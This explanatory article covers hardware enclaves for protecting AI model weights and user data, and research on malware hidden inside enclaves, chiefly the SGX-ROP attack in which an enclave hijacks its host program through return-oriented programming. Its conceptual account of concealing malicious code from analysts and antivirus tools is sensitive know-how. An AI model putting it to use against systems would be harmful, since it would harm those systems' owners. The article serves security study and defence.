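# Malicious code inside trusted execution enclaves: SGX-ROP and the sealing of AI model weights and evaluation code

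## Enclaves, attestation and who distrusts whom

A trusted execution environment (TEE) is a hardware-protected part of a processor or machine. Other software, including the operating system, cannot read or alter its memory. An enclave is a program or virtual machine running in a TEE, and its host is the program, operating system or machine that loads and runs it. Intel brought enclaves to ordinary PCs in 2015 with its Software Guard Extensions (SGX), and developers tried them for copy protection, cryptocurrency wallets, password managers and messaging apps. AI companies now run models inside enclaves so that server operators cannot read users' conversations or copy the model.

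The hardware protects malicious code in an enclave as well as any other code. In *Practical Enclave Malware with Intel SGX*, Schwarz, Weiser and Gruss (2019) built an enclave that took over the program that loaded it, an attack they named SGX-ROP.

### Why run code on a machine one does not trust

*Intel SGX Explained* (Costan and Devadas) calls the underlying problem secure remote computation, which means running software on a computer that an untrusted party owns and maintains, with some guarantee that the results are correct and the data stay private. Ordinary encryption solves only part of this problem. *Hardware-Enabled Security* (Bartock, Souppaya and Knoll, 2026), a draft report from the US standards institute NIST, notes that cloud customers usually encrypt data on disk and on the network but decrypt them for processing. Anyone who controls the operating system can then read them.

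Purely mathematical remedies exist, but they are slow. Fully homomorphic encryption allows computation on data that stay encrypted. It is not yet practical at the scale of AI inference (running a trained model to get answers), according to *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), a design paper by Pattern Labs, an AI security company, and Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. Zero-knowledge proofs can show that a particular model produced a particular output, but they slow computation by several orders of magnitude, according to Gloria Z's *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance* (2026).

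The chipmaker NVIDIA describes AI inference today as a compromise, because developers of leading models protect them by serving them only through their own cloud interfaces, while business customers want to process their data on machines they control. A customer could copy a model it received, and a developer could read any data sent to it. Renting the machine from a cloud company adds a third organisation that could do both.

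### What the hardware provides

SGX first isolates memory by setting aside a region that the processor blocks from all access outside an enclave. This blocks the operating system, attached devices and the hypervisor, the software that divides one machine among several virtual ones. The hardware also switches off debugging tools that would otherwise let an administrator pause the code and inspect it.

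Most of a computer's memory sits on chips outside the processor. With memory encryption, the processor encrypts data before sending them to those chips, using a key held in hardware registers that no software can read. The hypervisor still allocates memory but can read only ciphertext, though Gloria Z notes that the pattern of accesses remains visible.

Isolation and encryption are of little use to a remote user who cannot tell whether they are switched on or what is running inside the enclave. Two further features, measurement and attestation, address this. A measurement is a cryptographic hash of what the host loaded into the enclave at launch, so it changes if any of that input changes. An attestation is a report, signed with a hardware key, that gives the remote user the measurement. The user has reason to trust the signature because the manufacturer put a secret key into the chip and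 vouches for it with a certificate.

"Trusted" is a term of art here, and an enclave can be trusted without being trustworthy. Bartock and colleagues define a trusted element as one that another element relies on for something critical, and a trustworthy element as one that deserves such reliance.

### One launch, step by step

Suppose a company stores an encrypted AI model on a rented server and wants only its own program to be able to decrypt it. *Innovative Technology for CPU Based Attestation and Sealing* (Anati, Gueron and colleagues, 2013) describes Intel's procedure for SGX, and Costan and Devadas explain how the code is loaded into the enclave. The last step below follows the design by Pattern Labs and Anthropic.

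1. *Loading.* The server's operating system asks the processor to copy the enclave's code and starting data, in pages of 4 kilobytes, from ordinary memory into protected memory. The operating system has seen all of it, so none of it can be secret.
2. *Measuring.* As the pages go in, the processor logs their contents, their positions and their security settings, and hashes the log. When loading ends it fixes the hash, closes the enclave to further loading by this route and allows the code to run.
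3. *Challenge.* The company's key server sends a nonce, a random number used once, which stops anyone from replaying an old answer. The enclave creates a fresh pair of encryption keys, one public and one private. The processor then writes a report that ties the reply and the public key to the measurement.
4. *Signing.* A special enclave supplied by Intel, the Quoting Enclave, confirms that the report comes from the same machine and signs it. In the original design this is a group signature: an outsider can tell that a genuine Intel platform signed, but not which one.
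5. *Checking.* The key server checks the signature against the manufacturer's certificate, looks for its own nonce and compares the measurement with the value it expects.
6. *Key release.* If everything matches, the key server encrypts the model's decryption key with the enclave's public key and sends it over. Only the enclave has the private half, so only the enclave can recover the key and decrypt the model.

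Anyone can load any program into an enclave on that server, but the procedure prevents a program with the wrong measurement from getting the key.

The host can read an enclave's starting contents, so designers usually split the software in two. The processor measures only a generic program, the loader, which goes in at launch. The encrypted content, the payload, arrives afterwards, so an attestation does not show what the loader has received. In AI inference, the loader is a program that can run many different models, and the payload is the model itself.

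The IETF's *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture*, a 2023 document from the body that writes internet standards, gives general names to the roles. The attester produces evidence about itself, the verifier checks that evidence against a policy, and the relying party acts on the result. In the example, the key server is both verifier and relying party, but larger systems separate the two roles.

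NVIDIA's *Attestation and Key-Release Flow* describes the same sequence for a large model on a customer's own server. The model provider builds and signs the software image, encrypts the model and writes the release policy, and the customer's operator launches the image. The evidence must cover the processor, the graphics chip (GPU) and the image, all tied to one nonce. The verifier rejects stale evidence, unexpected firmware, disabled security features and revoked certificates. The service accepts requests only after the key has arrived and the model is in protected memory.

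### Two senses of "sealing"

Intel uses "sealing" in a narrow sense, to mean encrypting an enclave's data for storage on disk. An enclave's memory is lost when the enclave shuts down, so any data needed later must be saved this way. The processor supplies a key derived from the chip and the enclave's identity, and only a matching enclave on that chip can obtain the key again. Anati and colleagues explain that the developer can tie the key either to the enclave's exact measurement, which prevents every later version of the program from reading the data, or to the identity of whoever signed the enclave, which lets an updated version read it.

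In the wider sense, something is sealed if it is stored in encrypted form and decrypted only inside an enclave, wherever the key comes from. Model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) are typically sealed this way. The owner encrypts them once and keeps the key on a key server. Any machine that passes attestation can then open them, whereas data sealed in Intel's sense is bound to one chip.

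### SGX, confidential virtual machines and protected accelerators

An SGX enclave is inside the memory space of an ordinary program. The program calls the enclave at fixed entry points and gets control back, with the result, when the enclave finishes. The enclave runs with no more privilege than a normal application and cannot directly make requests to the operating system, such as opening a file. It can read and write the surrounding program's memory, but that program cannot read the enclave's memory. Intel designed it this way so that the two could share data. Intel has since dropped SGX from its desktop processors, starting with the 11th-generation Core line, but kept it on Xeon server chips.

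A confidential virtual machine is a whole virtual machine, with its own operating system, that the hardware protects from the machine running it. Intel's version is called Trust Domain Extensions (TDX) and AMD's is called SEV-SNP. Unlike an SGX enclave, it does not sit inside another program's memory. Developers can move existing software into it largely unchanged, whereas SGX required them to write software specially for it. But the protected area is larger. An SGX enclave need hold only the sensitive data and the code that works on them, while a confidential virtual machine also contains an operating system and its services, and a flaw in any of these could expose the contents.

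Large AI models run mostly on accelerators such as GPUs, which are separate chips with their own memory, so protecting the main processor is not enough. Pattern Labs and Anthropic distinguish two solutions. The first is to use an accelerator that has a protected mode with built-in isolation, encryption and attestation. NVIDIA introduced such a mode with its H100 chip in 2022. In a common arrangement, the enclave on the main processor decrypts the data, re-encrypts them for the accelerator and sends them to it, and each chip provides its own attestation. The second is to attach an accelerator without these features to the processor's enclave and rely on the processor or hypervisor to keep other software away from it. Data then travel between the chips unencrypted, and Pattern Labs and Anthropic say this approach is not completely secure.

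The largest models do not fit on one accelerator, so the links between accelerators need protection too. NVIDIA's *Confidential AI Solutions* lists protected modes for three generations of its chips (Hopper, Blackwell and Rubin) and for an entire rack, the Vera Rubin NVL72.

### Threat models and the parties

A threat model is a set of assumptions about who may be hostile, what they can do, and which attacks a design does not address. In confidential computing generally, the attacker controls everything outside the enclave. Intel's model for SGX adds that the enclave itself is fully trusted. Schwarz and colleagues reversed this model, so that the user trusts the operating system and the main program but not the enclave, which a third party supplied.

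| Party | What it controls | Whom it is assumed to distrust |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware vendor | Chip design, root keys, certificates | Nobody in particular; all the others have to trust the vendor |
| Host operator | Machine, operating system, network, power | Nobody in the standard model, where the operator is the suspect; the enclave author in the model of Schwarz and colleagues |
| Enclave author | The code that the processor measures | The host operator, and whoever wrote the other software on the machine |
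| Model owner | Model weights, conditions for key release | The host operator and the user; also the enclave author, if that is someone else |
| User | Prompts, documents, answers | The host operator and the model owner; also the enclave author, unless the code is open to inspection |
| Auditor | An outside check of code and attestations | The host operator and the model owner; under an international treaty, the hardware vendor as well |

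One organisation often fills several of these roles. In NVIDIA's design, the model owner also supplies the image that runs in the enclave, and the business that owns the data may also own the server. That business then runs software on its own hardware but cannot examine the software's memory. NVIDIA's *Trust & Threat Model* lists a malicious image from the model provider among the things the design does not protect against, along with vulnerable inference code, side channels (leaks through timing and other by-products of computation) and physical attack. The operator can always cut the electricity, block the network or refuse to launch the enclave.

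The vendor's role in the table is the hardest to accept outside commerce, because whoever can certify hardware keys could produce valid attestations for any measurement without having the chip. Gloria Z argues that this risk may be tolerable when the worry is a cloud company cutting corners. It is much less tolerable when two states are checking each other's compliance with an AI treaty, because a state may have physical access to the chips and influence over the company that makes them.

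### Return-oriented programming and the usual defences

An SGX enclave can open files or send messages only through its host. Schwarz and colleagues used return-oriented programming, a technique older than SGX, to make an enclave's host perform such actions against its will.

A running program uses a region of memory called the stack to store, among other things, the addresses where execution should resume when each function ends. Attackers once exploited programming errors to write their own code into the stack and make the program run it. Modern systems prevent this by marking writable memory as non-executable. Return-oriented programming (ROP) bypasses this defence by injecting only addresses. Each address points to a short fragment of the program's own code that ends in a return instruction, and each return sends the processor to the next fragment. With enough fragments in a suitable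 order, the attacker can make the program do almost anything.

The two standard defences are address randomisation and stack canaries. Address randomisation places the program's code and data at different locations each time it starts, so the attacker does not know where the fragments are. A stack canary is a secret value placed in front of a return address. The program checks it before returning and stops if it has changed, which catches an attacker who overwrote it to reach the return address. Both defences assume that the attacker cannot read the program's memory, but an enclave inside that memory can read it.

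## What an enclave hides from the machine that runs it

The isolation that protects a hospital's records on a rented cloud server also prevents anyone looking for malware from reading part of that server's memory. The host can still observe a good deal, which limits how much this helps an attacker.

### What the host can and cannot see

The table draws on Costan and Devadas's analysis of SGX and on *SoK* (Küçük, Moyle and colleagues, 2022), a critical survey of claims about enclave malware.

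| | Can the host see it? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Code and data loaded at launch | Yes | The operating system copies them in, and the enclave's file is on the disk |
| Code and data received after launch | No | They arrive encrypted, and only the enclave has the key |
| Working state, such as the contents of registers | No | The processor saves it inside the enclave and clears the registers before other code runs |
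| Detailed event sampling on the processor core | No | The processor switches it off on entry to the enclave |
| Chip-wide performance counters | Partly | They can reveal activity in the cache that the cores share |
| Memory | Location, size and pattern of use, but not contents | The operating system allocates it |
| Files and network traffic | Yes, though the contents may be encrypted | They pass through the host |
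| Running time and processor load | Yes | The operating system schedules the enclave |

Performance counters record events inside the processor, such as requests that its fast cache memory could not serve. Programmers use them to find slow code, and security tools can use them to spot some attacks. When the processor enters an enclave, it turns off much of this recording, along with any breakpoints set there. According to Intel's manual, cited in *SGX* (Davenport and Ford, 2014), a whole enclave looks to a debugger like one "giant instruction" unless the developer has allowed debugging. An analyst can then see the enclave's inputs and outputs but not the steps between them.

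The operating system manages the tables that map an enclave's memory, so it can learn which 4-kilobyte pages the enclave touches and in what order. Costan and Devadas cite a working attack of this kind and consider it an immediate concern for image-processing software. In principle, a malware analyst could exploit the same leak, although knowing which pages a program used is far from enough to determine what it does.

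On a personal computer, anything an enclave shows its user must leave the enclave. Joanna Rutkowska, a security researcher then working on the Qubes operating system, noted in *Thoughts on Intel's upcoming Software Guard Extensions (Part 1)* (2013) that Intel had no protected path for keyboard input and had published few details of one for the screen. Malware outside the enclave could therefore take screenshots of a decrypted document or imitate the user's typing. Davenport and Ford observed that the lack of protected input and output hampers attackers who use enclaves as well as defenders.

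The host also decides whether an enclave runs at all. Creating one takes a privileged instruction, so an operating system could reserve enclaves for a list of approved programs, as Davenport and Ford suggested. Once an enclave is running, the operating system controls its processor time and memory and can end it at any moment. Küçük and colleagues list behaviour that might prompt this, such as suspicious network traffic or an unnecessarily long run. An enclave cannot restart itself after being killed or after a reboot, so an ordinary program has to launch it again. But stopping an enclave also erases its memory, so an administrator who kills a suspicious one loses the chance to find out what it was doing.

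### Loaders and payloads

The host can inspect an enclave's starting contents before launch, but if those contents are only a loader, the inspection won't reveal the payload it loads later. Rutkowska analyzed this problem in *Thoughts on Intel's upcoming Software Guard Extensions (Part 2)* (2013), two years before SGX reached the market.

Rutkowska imagined a user downloading a program with three parts. An ordinary, readable part creates an enclave and copies a small loader into it. The loader, also readable, uses attestation to get a key from a remote server, then decrypts the third part, the payload, which contains everything the program actually does. The sequence is the same as the key release for an AI model described earlier, with a malware author in place of the model's owner.

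An inspector who opens this program before launch finds code that contacts a server, receives a key and decrypts a file. This isn't incriminating, because legitimate enclaves do it too. *SGX Secure Enclaves In Practice* (Aumasson, 2016) describes an enclave that gives clients a public key and then runs whatever encrypted code they send. Golem's *Introducing Graphene-ng* presents a system for running arbitrary payloads in enclaves, and software that serves sealed AI models works similarly.

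An analyst also cannot get the key by modifying the loader to print it, because the change alters the loader's measurement and the server then withholds the key. Outside an enclave, the loader cannot produce a valid attestation. Davenport and Ford add that software cannot usefully emulate an enclave, which rules out the standard technique of running suspicious code in a simulated machine and watching it.

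Schwarz and colleagues give several reasons why Intel's original requirement to approve each enclave launch does not keep malicious code out of enclaves. Intel approved developers' signing keys but did not examine each enclave signed with them. A student told the team that such a key was easy to get. The second version of SGX allows launches without Intel's involvement. An attacker could also break into a respectable software company's systems and add malicious code to an enclave that customers already trust.

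### Why obfuscation is easier to undo

Malware authors have long tried to make their code hard to read by encrypting it on disk, scrambling its structure or rewriting it with every copy. These methods slow analysts down, but the code has to become readable before the processor can run it, and this happens on a machine the analyst controls. A patient analyst can stop the program at that point and copy the code out of memory.

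In an enclave, the readable code exists only inside the processor. Rutkowska worried that this would make it impossible to inspect. She conceded that hardly anyone inspects the commercial software they use, but a few determined people do take programs apart, even heavily obfuscated ones, and SGX would stop them however much time they had.

When analysts deobfuscate malware, they often find the software flaw it exploits, and the software's developer can then fix it. But Schwarz and colleagues warn that enclaves could hold ready-made exploits that nobody else can examine until an attacker uses them.

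The barrier depends on the hardware and on Intel's keys. Anyone with the private keys that sign attestations could run a loader under a debugger and still convince the server that the loader was in an enclave. Rutkowska saw that this would expose hidden malware but also ruin the trusted cloud. Giving antivirus companies official access to enclaves would have the same effect. Davenport and Ford doubted that such access was possible without absolute trust in those companies, whose software would then become an attractive target.

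### The dispute before SGX-ROP

Davenport and Ford gave specific examples of Rutkowska's concern. In one, the operator of a botnet (a network of hijacked computers) uses attestation to ensure that only genuine enclaves receive its malware. Defenders then cannot scan memory for the malware or write a signature that identifies it, so they have to look for its effects, such as changes to files. In another, a video-game cheat hides from anti-cheating software that searches memory for known cheats.

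They also noticed that a defender who moves ordinary programs into enclaves has to let them communicate with one another, and every channel is a possible way in, while an attacker's enclave needs no such channels. Both authors were writing before they had seen a chip with SGX, and they acknowledged that Intel might already have dealt with some of the problems.

In 2016, Costan and Devadas argued the opposite, calling it a myth that an enclave can host malware. They expected Intel to use the myth to justify its control over enclave launches. They thought this control served mainly to make developers sign licensing agreements. In their view, an enclave could do no more harm than an ordinary application, and antivirus software could deal with malicious enclaves by analysing them before they load and watching their input and output. The loader is a good way around the analysis, but it doesn't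 stop antivirus software from watching input and output.

Aumasson made the most familiar version of the objection. An enclave is "severely limited" compared with a normal program, even though people who hear about unreadable programs assume that criminals will build "super malware". It cannot make system calls, the requests to the operating system that it would need to open a file or send data. Malicious code in an enclave can therefore perform any computation but needs the host's help to act on the result. Rudnai (2019) later made a similar case in *Dispelling Myths Around SGX Malware*, written for the antivirus company Symantec, but remarked that Intel's design appeared to assume that only trusted actors would use enclaves and that bad ones could not obtain signing keys.

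Some attacks need no system calls. *Malware Guard Extension* (Schwarz, Weiser, Gruss and two co-authors, 2017) used SGX to hide malware and steal cryptographic keys, according to Schneier on Security's *Using Intel's SGX to Attack Itself* (2017). Programs on one processor share its cache, so a program can time its own memory accesses to infer what other programs have been doing. In their conference slides *SGX*, Gruss, Schwarz and Lipp (2019) report that a malicious enclave recovered a complete 4096-bit RSA key in about five minutes. They compared performance counters for the attack with and without SGX and concluded that an enclave can hide the attack completely.

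The result is narrow because, according to the slides, most cryptographic libraries now avoid this kind of leak by default. Küçük and colleagues add that defenders did not see the attack because it never touched files or the operating system, where they look.

In 2018, Marion Marschalek demonstrated a way around the system-call limit. In the abstract of her talk, *The Wolf In SGX Clothing*, she calls SGX a "blind spot by definition" for people who hunt intruders and asks for a realistic account of what it can hide. In her demonstration, as Schwarz and colleagues describe it, the enclave contained ransomware, and the host program around it forwarded the enclave's requests to the operating system. Because the host program was part of the attack, an investigator could examine it, find the forwarding code and learn something about what the enclave was able to do.

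### What the objection leaves unanswered

Schwarz and colleagues agree that, apart from side channels, an enclave can do no more harm than an ordinary process, but they point out that malware usually does its damage from ordinary processes. On a personal computer, a program running with the user's permissions can typically read that user's documents, encrypt them for ransom and send email in the user's name. An enclave with a cooperating host can do all of this while keeping its code secret.

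If the host is innocent, the objection depends on the enclave keeping to the agreed interface, and SGX doesn't force it to. SGX-ROP, the subject of the next section, exploited this. Gruss and colleagues quote Intel's response that research on malicious enclaves rests on assumptions outside the SGX threat model, since SGX protects the code in an enclave but doesn't guarantee that the code comes from a trusted source. Intel describes the design accurately, but the design leaves users to decide which enclaves to trust without being able to see what they run.

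An enclave can also do more than an ordinary process in at least one way. If an error appears in protected memory, the processor's integrity check halts the whole machine. Gruss and colleagues cite research showing that a malicious enclave could trigger such a halt on a cloud server and cut off every other customer on it.

Küçük and colleagues made the fullest case for the sceptics after SGX-ROP was published. They compared enclave malware with ordinary malware on eleven characteristics, including persistence, privileges, number of possible victims and maintenance cost, and judged that the enclave made malware weaker on every one. Enclave malware needs another program to start it and pass on its messages. It runs with a normal user's privileges, whereas the most capable ordinary malware runs in the operating system's kernel. It also works only on machines with SGX, which Intel no longer puts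 in consumer processors.

They mainly argue that security products can still detect malware in an enclave by its behaviour. Modern products already rely heavily on behaviour, because ordinary malware disguises its code well enough to get past simple scans. A program that encrypts thousands of files looks suspicious even if nobody can read its code. An enclave might even stand out more, because it communicates with the outside only through a few channels that the operating system manages, while ordinary malware can hide among hundreds of other programs.

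Küçük and colleagues were also unimpressed by the demonstrations. A 2016 report from the University of Amsterdam had claimed that malware could benefit from SGX, but according to them its enclave only downloaded static text and did nothing malicious with it. Another team had proposed that ransomware generate its keys inside an enclave, where recovery tools could not reach them. Criminals had already solved that problem years earlier by keeping the keys on their own servers.

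This argument is persuasive for mass-market crime, since someone who wants to infect a million home computers has little reason to write for SGX. But Küçük and colleagues set aside advanced persistent threats, the patient and well-funded intrusions usually associated with states. Those attackers value secrecy most and are least deterred by a small number of targets. The comparison also treats the enclave as a replacement for ordinary malware, but an attacker could use both, with conventional code doing the visible work and an enclave protecting only the part worth hiding, such as an unknown exploit or the list of intended victims. A payload that waits months for a signal also shows no suspicious behaviour until the signal comes, so it looks like any other idle enclave.

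Küçük and colleagues based their argument on the design of SGX and did not test security products against malicious enclaves, so it is uncertain how often such products would catch one.

### Enclave malware on Windows

Intel has retreated from SGX on personal computers, but Windows has its own enclaves as part of virtualization-based security (VBS). In VBS, Microsoft's hypervisor, Hyper-V, separates the system into two levels of trust. Ordinary programs and the normal core of Windows run at the lower level and cannot read memory that belongs to the higher one. A VBS enclave is a part of an ordinary process that runs at the higher level. Microsoft tells developers that the host process cannot read or write the enclave's memory, but the enclave can read and write the host's, as in SGX.

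David (2025), of the internet security company Akamai, presented research on malware in these enclaves at the hacker conference DEF CON, in *Virtualization-Based (In)security*. According to Akamai, Windows loads code into an enclave only if it carries a signature based on a special Microsoft certificate, but any process may load a module that has this signature. The researchers therefore looked for legitimately signed modules that an attacker could misuse.

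One way an attacker could run code at the higher level of trust was through an enclave module that a developer had released with debugging left on. Some monitoring tools would miss this code, but security software can read the memory of a debuggable enclave. Microsoft already urges developers not to ship modules with debugging enabled.

The researchers also tried a signed module, used by the Edge browser, that had a known flaw. A Windows protection against unsigned code stopped them from running their own code inside the enclave, but the flaw still let them hide malicious code there. The code could stay in protected memory most of the time and appear in ordinary memory only briefly, when it ran, so a scan would probably miss it. They showed separately that code in an enclave can check whether someone is analysing the program and, if so, shut the program down.

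Akamai believes an analyst would have to debug Hyper-V itself or the protected core of Windows to analyze the best version of this malware. This is hard but possible. The same approach would not work on an SGX enclave, which is designed so that no hypervisor can read it.

The summary of David's talk describes implants that "can go completely undetected". Akamai calls the attacks largely theoretical for now, but expects skilled criminals to do their own research. It also sees an advantage for defenders, because so few programs use VBS enclaves that an unexpected one stands out. A company can list the legitimate uses on its machines and investigate anything else.

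### Have criminals used enclaves?

None of this research reports a confirmed case of criminals hiding malware in an enclave. Researchers built all the examples described above. The lack of reports is weaker evidence that no such malware exists than it would be for most malware, because an investigator who found a malicious enclave might never recover the payload and could mistake the loader for a harmless program. Still, a large campaign would have left loaders, network traffic and damaged files on many machines, and someone would probably have noticed.

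Attackers hide in ordinary virtual machines, which need no special hardware protection. Security Risk Advisors' *The Virtualized Threat* (2026) names three groups that have used Hyper-V this way: the Akira ransomware gang, UNC3886 and the Russian-backed Curly COMrades. Curly COMrades installed a small Linux virtual machine on victims' Windows computers and ran its malware there. The virtual machine used 120 megabytes of disk space and 256 megabytes of memory. The group named it after a common Windows feature for developers, presumably so that anyone reading the logs would ignore it. CybersecAsia's *Attackers exploit hidden virtual machines to evade detection, maintain network persistence* (2025) also reports malware in small virtual machines on Windows computers, in intrusions dating from July 2025.

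The security software on these computers monitored Windows, where a virtual machine looks like one more hypervisor process, so it could not see the programs running inside. A feature already built into Windows thus gave the attackers much of the concealment that Rutkowska had feared from SGX, which supports Küçük and colleagues' view that criminals can manage without enclaves. But once the malware is found, the computer's owner can copy an ordinary virtual machine's disk and memory and study the malware, as investigators did with the tools of Curly COMrades, whereas the owner can only switch an enclave off.

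## SGX-ROP: an enclave that attacks the program that loads it

Marschalek's ransomware enclave needed a host program written to carry out its requests. In 2019, Schwarz and colleagues at Graz University of Technology in Austria removed that requirement. Their enclave took over a benign host program without exploiting a bug in the program or the processor.

The SGX-ROP paper describes research on enclave malware as vague about the threat model. People who called enclaves harmless and people who called them dangerous often disagreed about who was supposed to be attacking whom. The paper therefore states its assumptions in some detail, and its result depends on them.

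### Who trusts whom

Under Intel's threat model, SGX protects an enclave from the machine it runs on. Schwarz and colleagues asked what a malicious enclave could do to the machine's owner.

| | Intel's model | Model of Schwarz and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Operating system | Possibly hostile | Trusted |
| Host program | Possibly hostile | Honest and free of bugs |
| Enclave | Fully trusted | Controlled by the attacker |
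| What needs protection | The enclave's code and data | The user's machine and files |

In the threat model, the user may be a private individual, an employee or a company's system administrator. The user's machine runs current antivirus software, a fair assumption for Windows computers because Windows 10 includes it.

In the threat model, the host program has no exploitable bugs and uses address randomisation and stack canaries. Assuming no exploitable bugs favours the defender, since most real programs have some bugs. It also rules out the usual first step of a return-oriented programming attack, where the attacker needs a programming error to get any control over the program's memory.

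The program depends on an enclave that somebody else wrote. The two communicate through a narrow interface, perhaps a single function that the program can call. An enclave that used only this interface could not harm the program.

The attacker controls the enclave and hides its real contents behind a generic loader. The attacker wants to run arbitrary code with the host program's privileges. They also want plausible deniability, so nothing should reveal the malware until they trigger it. This would let them attack many machines at once or one chosen person.

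Finally, the threat model assumes that the SGX hardware works as Intel intended, so a successful attack would be evidence against SGX's design and not merely against a faulty chip.

### How a user might come to run a hostile enclave

The least familiar of these assumptions is that a benign program would load an enclave that the program's developer cannot vouch for. Schwarz and colleagues describe three scenarios in which this could happen.

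In one scenario, a criminal distributes a computer game that requires an enclave for copy protection, or a messaging app that requires one for security. This fits the threat model only loosely, because a criminal who writes the whole program could make the host cooperate, as Marschalek did. SGX-ROP still helps the criminal, because an investigator who took the host program apart would find nothing wrong with it.

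In another scenario, which matches the assumptions best, the criminal supplies only the enclave. It does something useful, such as decoding an unusual video format, and developers of legitimate programs include it as they would any other third-party component.

In the last scenario, a government might endorse an app that uses an enclave to issue legally binding digital signatures, or might use its laws to make a vendor sign a malicious enclave in place of a harmless one. The paper cites a 2017 German law on criminal procedure and released documents about FBI spyware to show that states are interested in such tools.

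In the published conference version, Schwarz and colleagues added the precedent of Sony, which in the early 2000s shipped millions of music CDs whose copy protection installed a rootkit, a program that hides itself from the computer's owner. The example shows that a well-known company, and not only a criminal, may put hostile code in a legitimate product. The security researcher Mark Russinovich exposed the rootkit in 2005 by examining it on a computer, which he could not have done if the code had been readable only inside an enclave.

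### One-way isolation

The attack was possible because SGX protects the enclave from the host but not the host from the enclave. The enclave can read and write all of the host's memory, including data not intended for the enclave.

SGX bars an enclave from making system calls and lets it execute only its own code. If the enclave tries to jump into the host's code, the processor raises an error and the enclave stops. The argument that malicious enclaves are harmless was based on these rules, which limit only what the enclave itself executes. The code the host executes later depends on what is in the host's memory, so an enclave that can change that memory can influence what the host does after it regains control.

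SGX-ROP used this to make the host run fragments of its existing code in an order the attacker chose. The host, rather than the enclave, made the system calls with its own permissions, so they appeared to the operating system to come from an ordinary program.

Address randomisation and stack canaries did not stop the attack, because the enclave could read the memory they depend on keeping secret. The SGX-ROP paper notes that the attack also needs no memory error in the host, so writing the host more carefully would not have prevented it.

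Schwarz and colleagues think that protecting the host by moving it into its own enclave is impractical for many programs and impossible for some code. Code in an enclave cannot use the operating system directly, two enclaves can exchange data only through encrypted messages, which add overhead, and developers would have to adapt existing software.

Different host programs may load the same enclave, so its author cannot know in advance how the host's memory is arranged, and an enclave that touches an invalid address crashes. SGX-ROP used Transactional Synchronization Extensions (TSX), a feature of some Intel processors, to let the enclave explore the host's memory without crashing. TSX lets a program group several memory operations into a transaction, which either takes effect as a whole or leaves memory as it was. Intel intended it to speed up programs in which several threads work on the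 same data.

This version of the attack relied on TSX, which Intel could switch off, but one-way isolation is part of the design of SGX.

### The test

Schwarz and colleagues ran their experiments on a computer with 16 gigabytes of memory and an Intel i7-6700K, a desktop processor from the first generation with SGX. They wrote a harmless host program that loaded a malicious enclave.

The SGX-ROP demonstration used the narrowest interface that SGX permits. The host could call the enclave, but the enclave could not make outward calls, which enclaves normally use to request services from the host, such as opening a file. The host also gave the enclave no memory addresses to start from.

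Address randomisation, stack canaries and address sanitizer were active in the host. Address sanitizer adds checks to a program to catch invalid memory accesses while it runs. It checks only the code compiled with it, which did not include the attacker's enclave.

The enclave made the host create a new file and display a ransom message, after which the host continued running normally. The complete attack took 20.8 seconds on average. This shows that the attack was practical, but the paper doesn't report the number of runs or the failure rate, so its reliability is unknown.

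This result contradicts a reassurance that the SGX-ROP paper quotes from Adamski's 2018 overview of SGX, that analysing an application reveals a lot about what its enclave can do. In the test, the approved interface gave the enclave no access to the file system, so an analyst who studied the host would have wrongly concluded that the enclave could not create a file.

The researchers also say that SGX-ROP is "always possible on current applications" that include a malicious enclave. To support this, they examined two widely used pieces of software: Intel's SGX development kit, which was the most common basis for SGX programs, and Graphene-SGX, which runs unmodified programs inside enclaves. Both brought enough reusable code and unused memory into the host for such an attack. This is good reason to expect the attack to work widely, but the researchers demonstrated it in full only against one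 small program they had written themselves, and they did not report attacking a commercial product.

### Limits of the result

The enclave gained only the privileges of its host program. It did not take over the operating system, read other users' files, or break into other enclaves. This is consistent with Costan and Devadas's earlier argument that an enclave can do no more harm than an ordinary application. But SGX-ROP also shows that a narrow interface cannot limit an enclave to fewer privileges than its host program has.

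The harm this can do depends on the host. The paper describes the danger as a combination of SGX-ROP and poor isolation between applications on personal computers. If the operating system confined a video player to its own folder, an enclave that took over the player would be confined to that folder too.

The demonstration was also milder than a real attack. The enclave created a file, whereas ransomware would encrypt existing ones. According to the paper, the same method would allow far more complex malware, including complete exploits for undisclosed flaws, and nothing in the test contradicts this.

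"Practical Enclave Malware with Intel SGX" calls the attack stealthy because it restores the host's normal operation, and because exploring memory through TSX causes no errors visible to the operating system and does not show up in the processor's performance counters. But the reported test did not include antivirus software, although the threat model does. Creating a file and showing a message are visible actions, and a product that monitors behaviour might react to a program that began encrypting documents, whatever the cause. The software examined was also for Linux, although the paper's argument about antivirus protection concerns Windows.

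Control-flow integrity is a stricter family of defences that checks whether a program jumps only to places its developer intended. "Practical Enclave Malware with Intel SGX" cites earlier research to argue that an attacker who can write anywhere in a program's memory can defeat even strong versions of it. The experiment did not test this claim, because the host program did not use control-flow integrity.

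### Intel's reply

According to PortSwigger's *Chip giant’s hardware-based memory encryption feature open to abuse*, a spokesperson said that Intel knew of this research and that it was "based upon assumptions that are outside the threat model for Intel SGX". Intel also advised people to use programs, files, apps and plugins from trusted sources, and thanked Schwarz, Weiser and Gruss for their research and for coordinating its disclosure. SecurityWeek received the same statement.

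The names show that Intel meant SGX-ROP, which PortSwigger had asked about, and not the 2017 work on stealing keys from inside an enclave, which Schwarz, Weiser and Gruss had published with two other co-authors. The team later quoted this reply in its conference slides, under the heading "Threat Model".

The conference version of the paper acknowledges "a generous gift from Intel" among its funding sources, so the researchers and Intel were not on hostile terms.

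Intel did not dispute that the attack worked, but it disagreed with Schwarz and colleagues about whether SGX's threat model was complete. The researchers do not claim that SGX failed to protect an enclave, and they accept that Intel's model fits many uses, such as cloud computing with sensitive data. But they object that it "provides no means to protect other software", even though SGX also runs on personal computers, where a program's developer and user may have good reason to distrust an enclave.

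Bruce Schneier, who writes about computer security, agreed with the researchers. In *Attacking the Intel Secure Enclave*, a post on Schneier on Security, he wrote that Intel and AMD had both assumed that enclaves would run only trustworthy code, and had built no mechanism to deal with malicious enclaves because they had not imagined needing one. The paper tested only Intel's SGX, so its results don't cover his remark about AMD.

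Intel's advice to use trusted sources is sensible and would protect a developer who refuses enclaves from unknown suppliers. It helps less if a government compels a reputable vendor to supply a malicious enclave, or if an attacker has broken into the vendor's systems.

Intel has also abandoned its own list of approved signing keys. In the release notes for its SGX software, Intel says it has removed the code that managed the list, and it recommends launch control through the SGX driver in the Linux kernel. The machine's owner now decides which enclaves can launch. That is better for anyone who did not want Intel to have a veto, but Intel no longer vouches for enclave developers even to the limited extent it once did.

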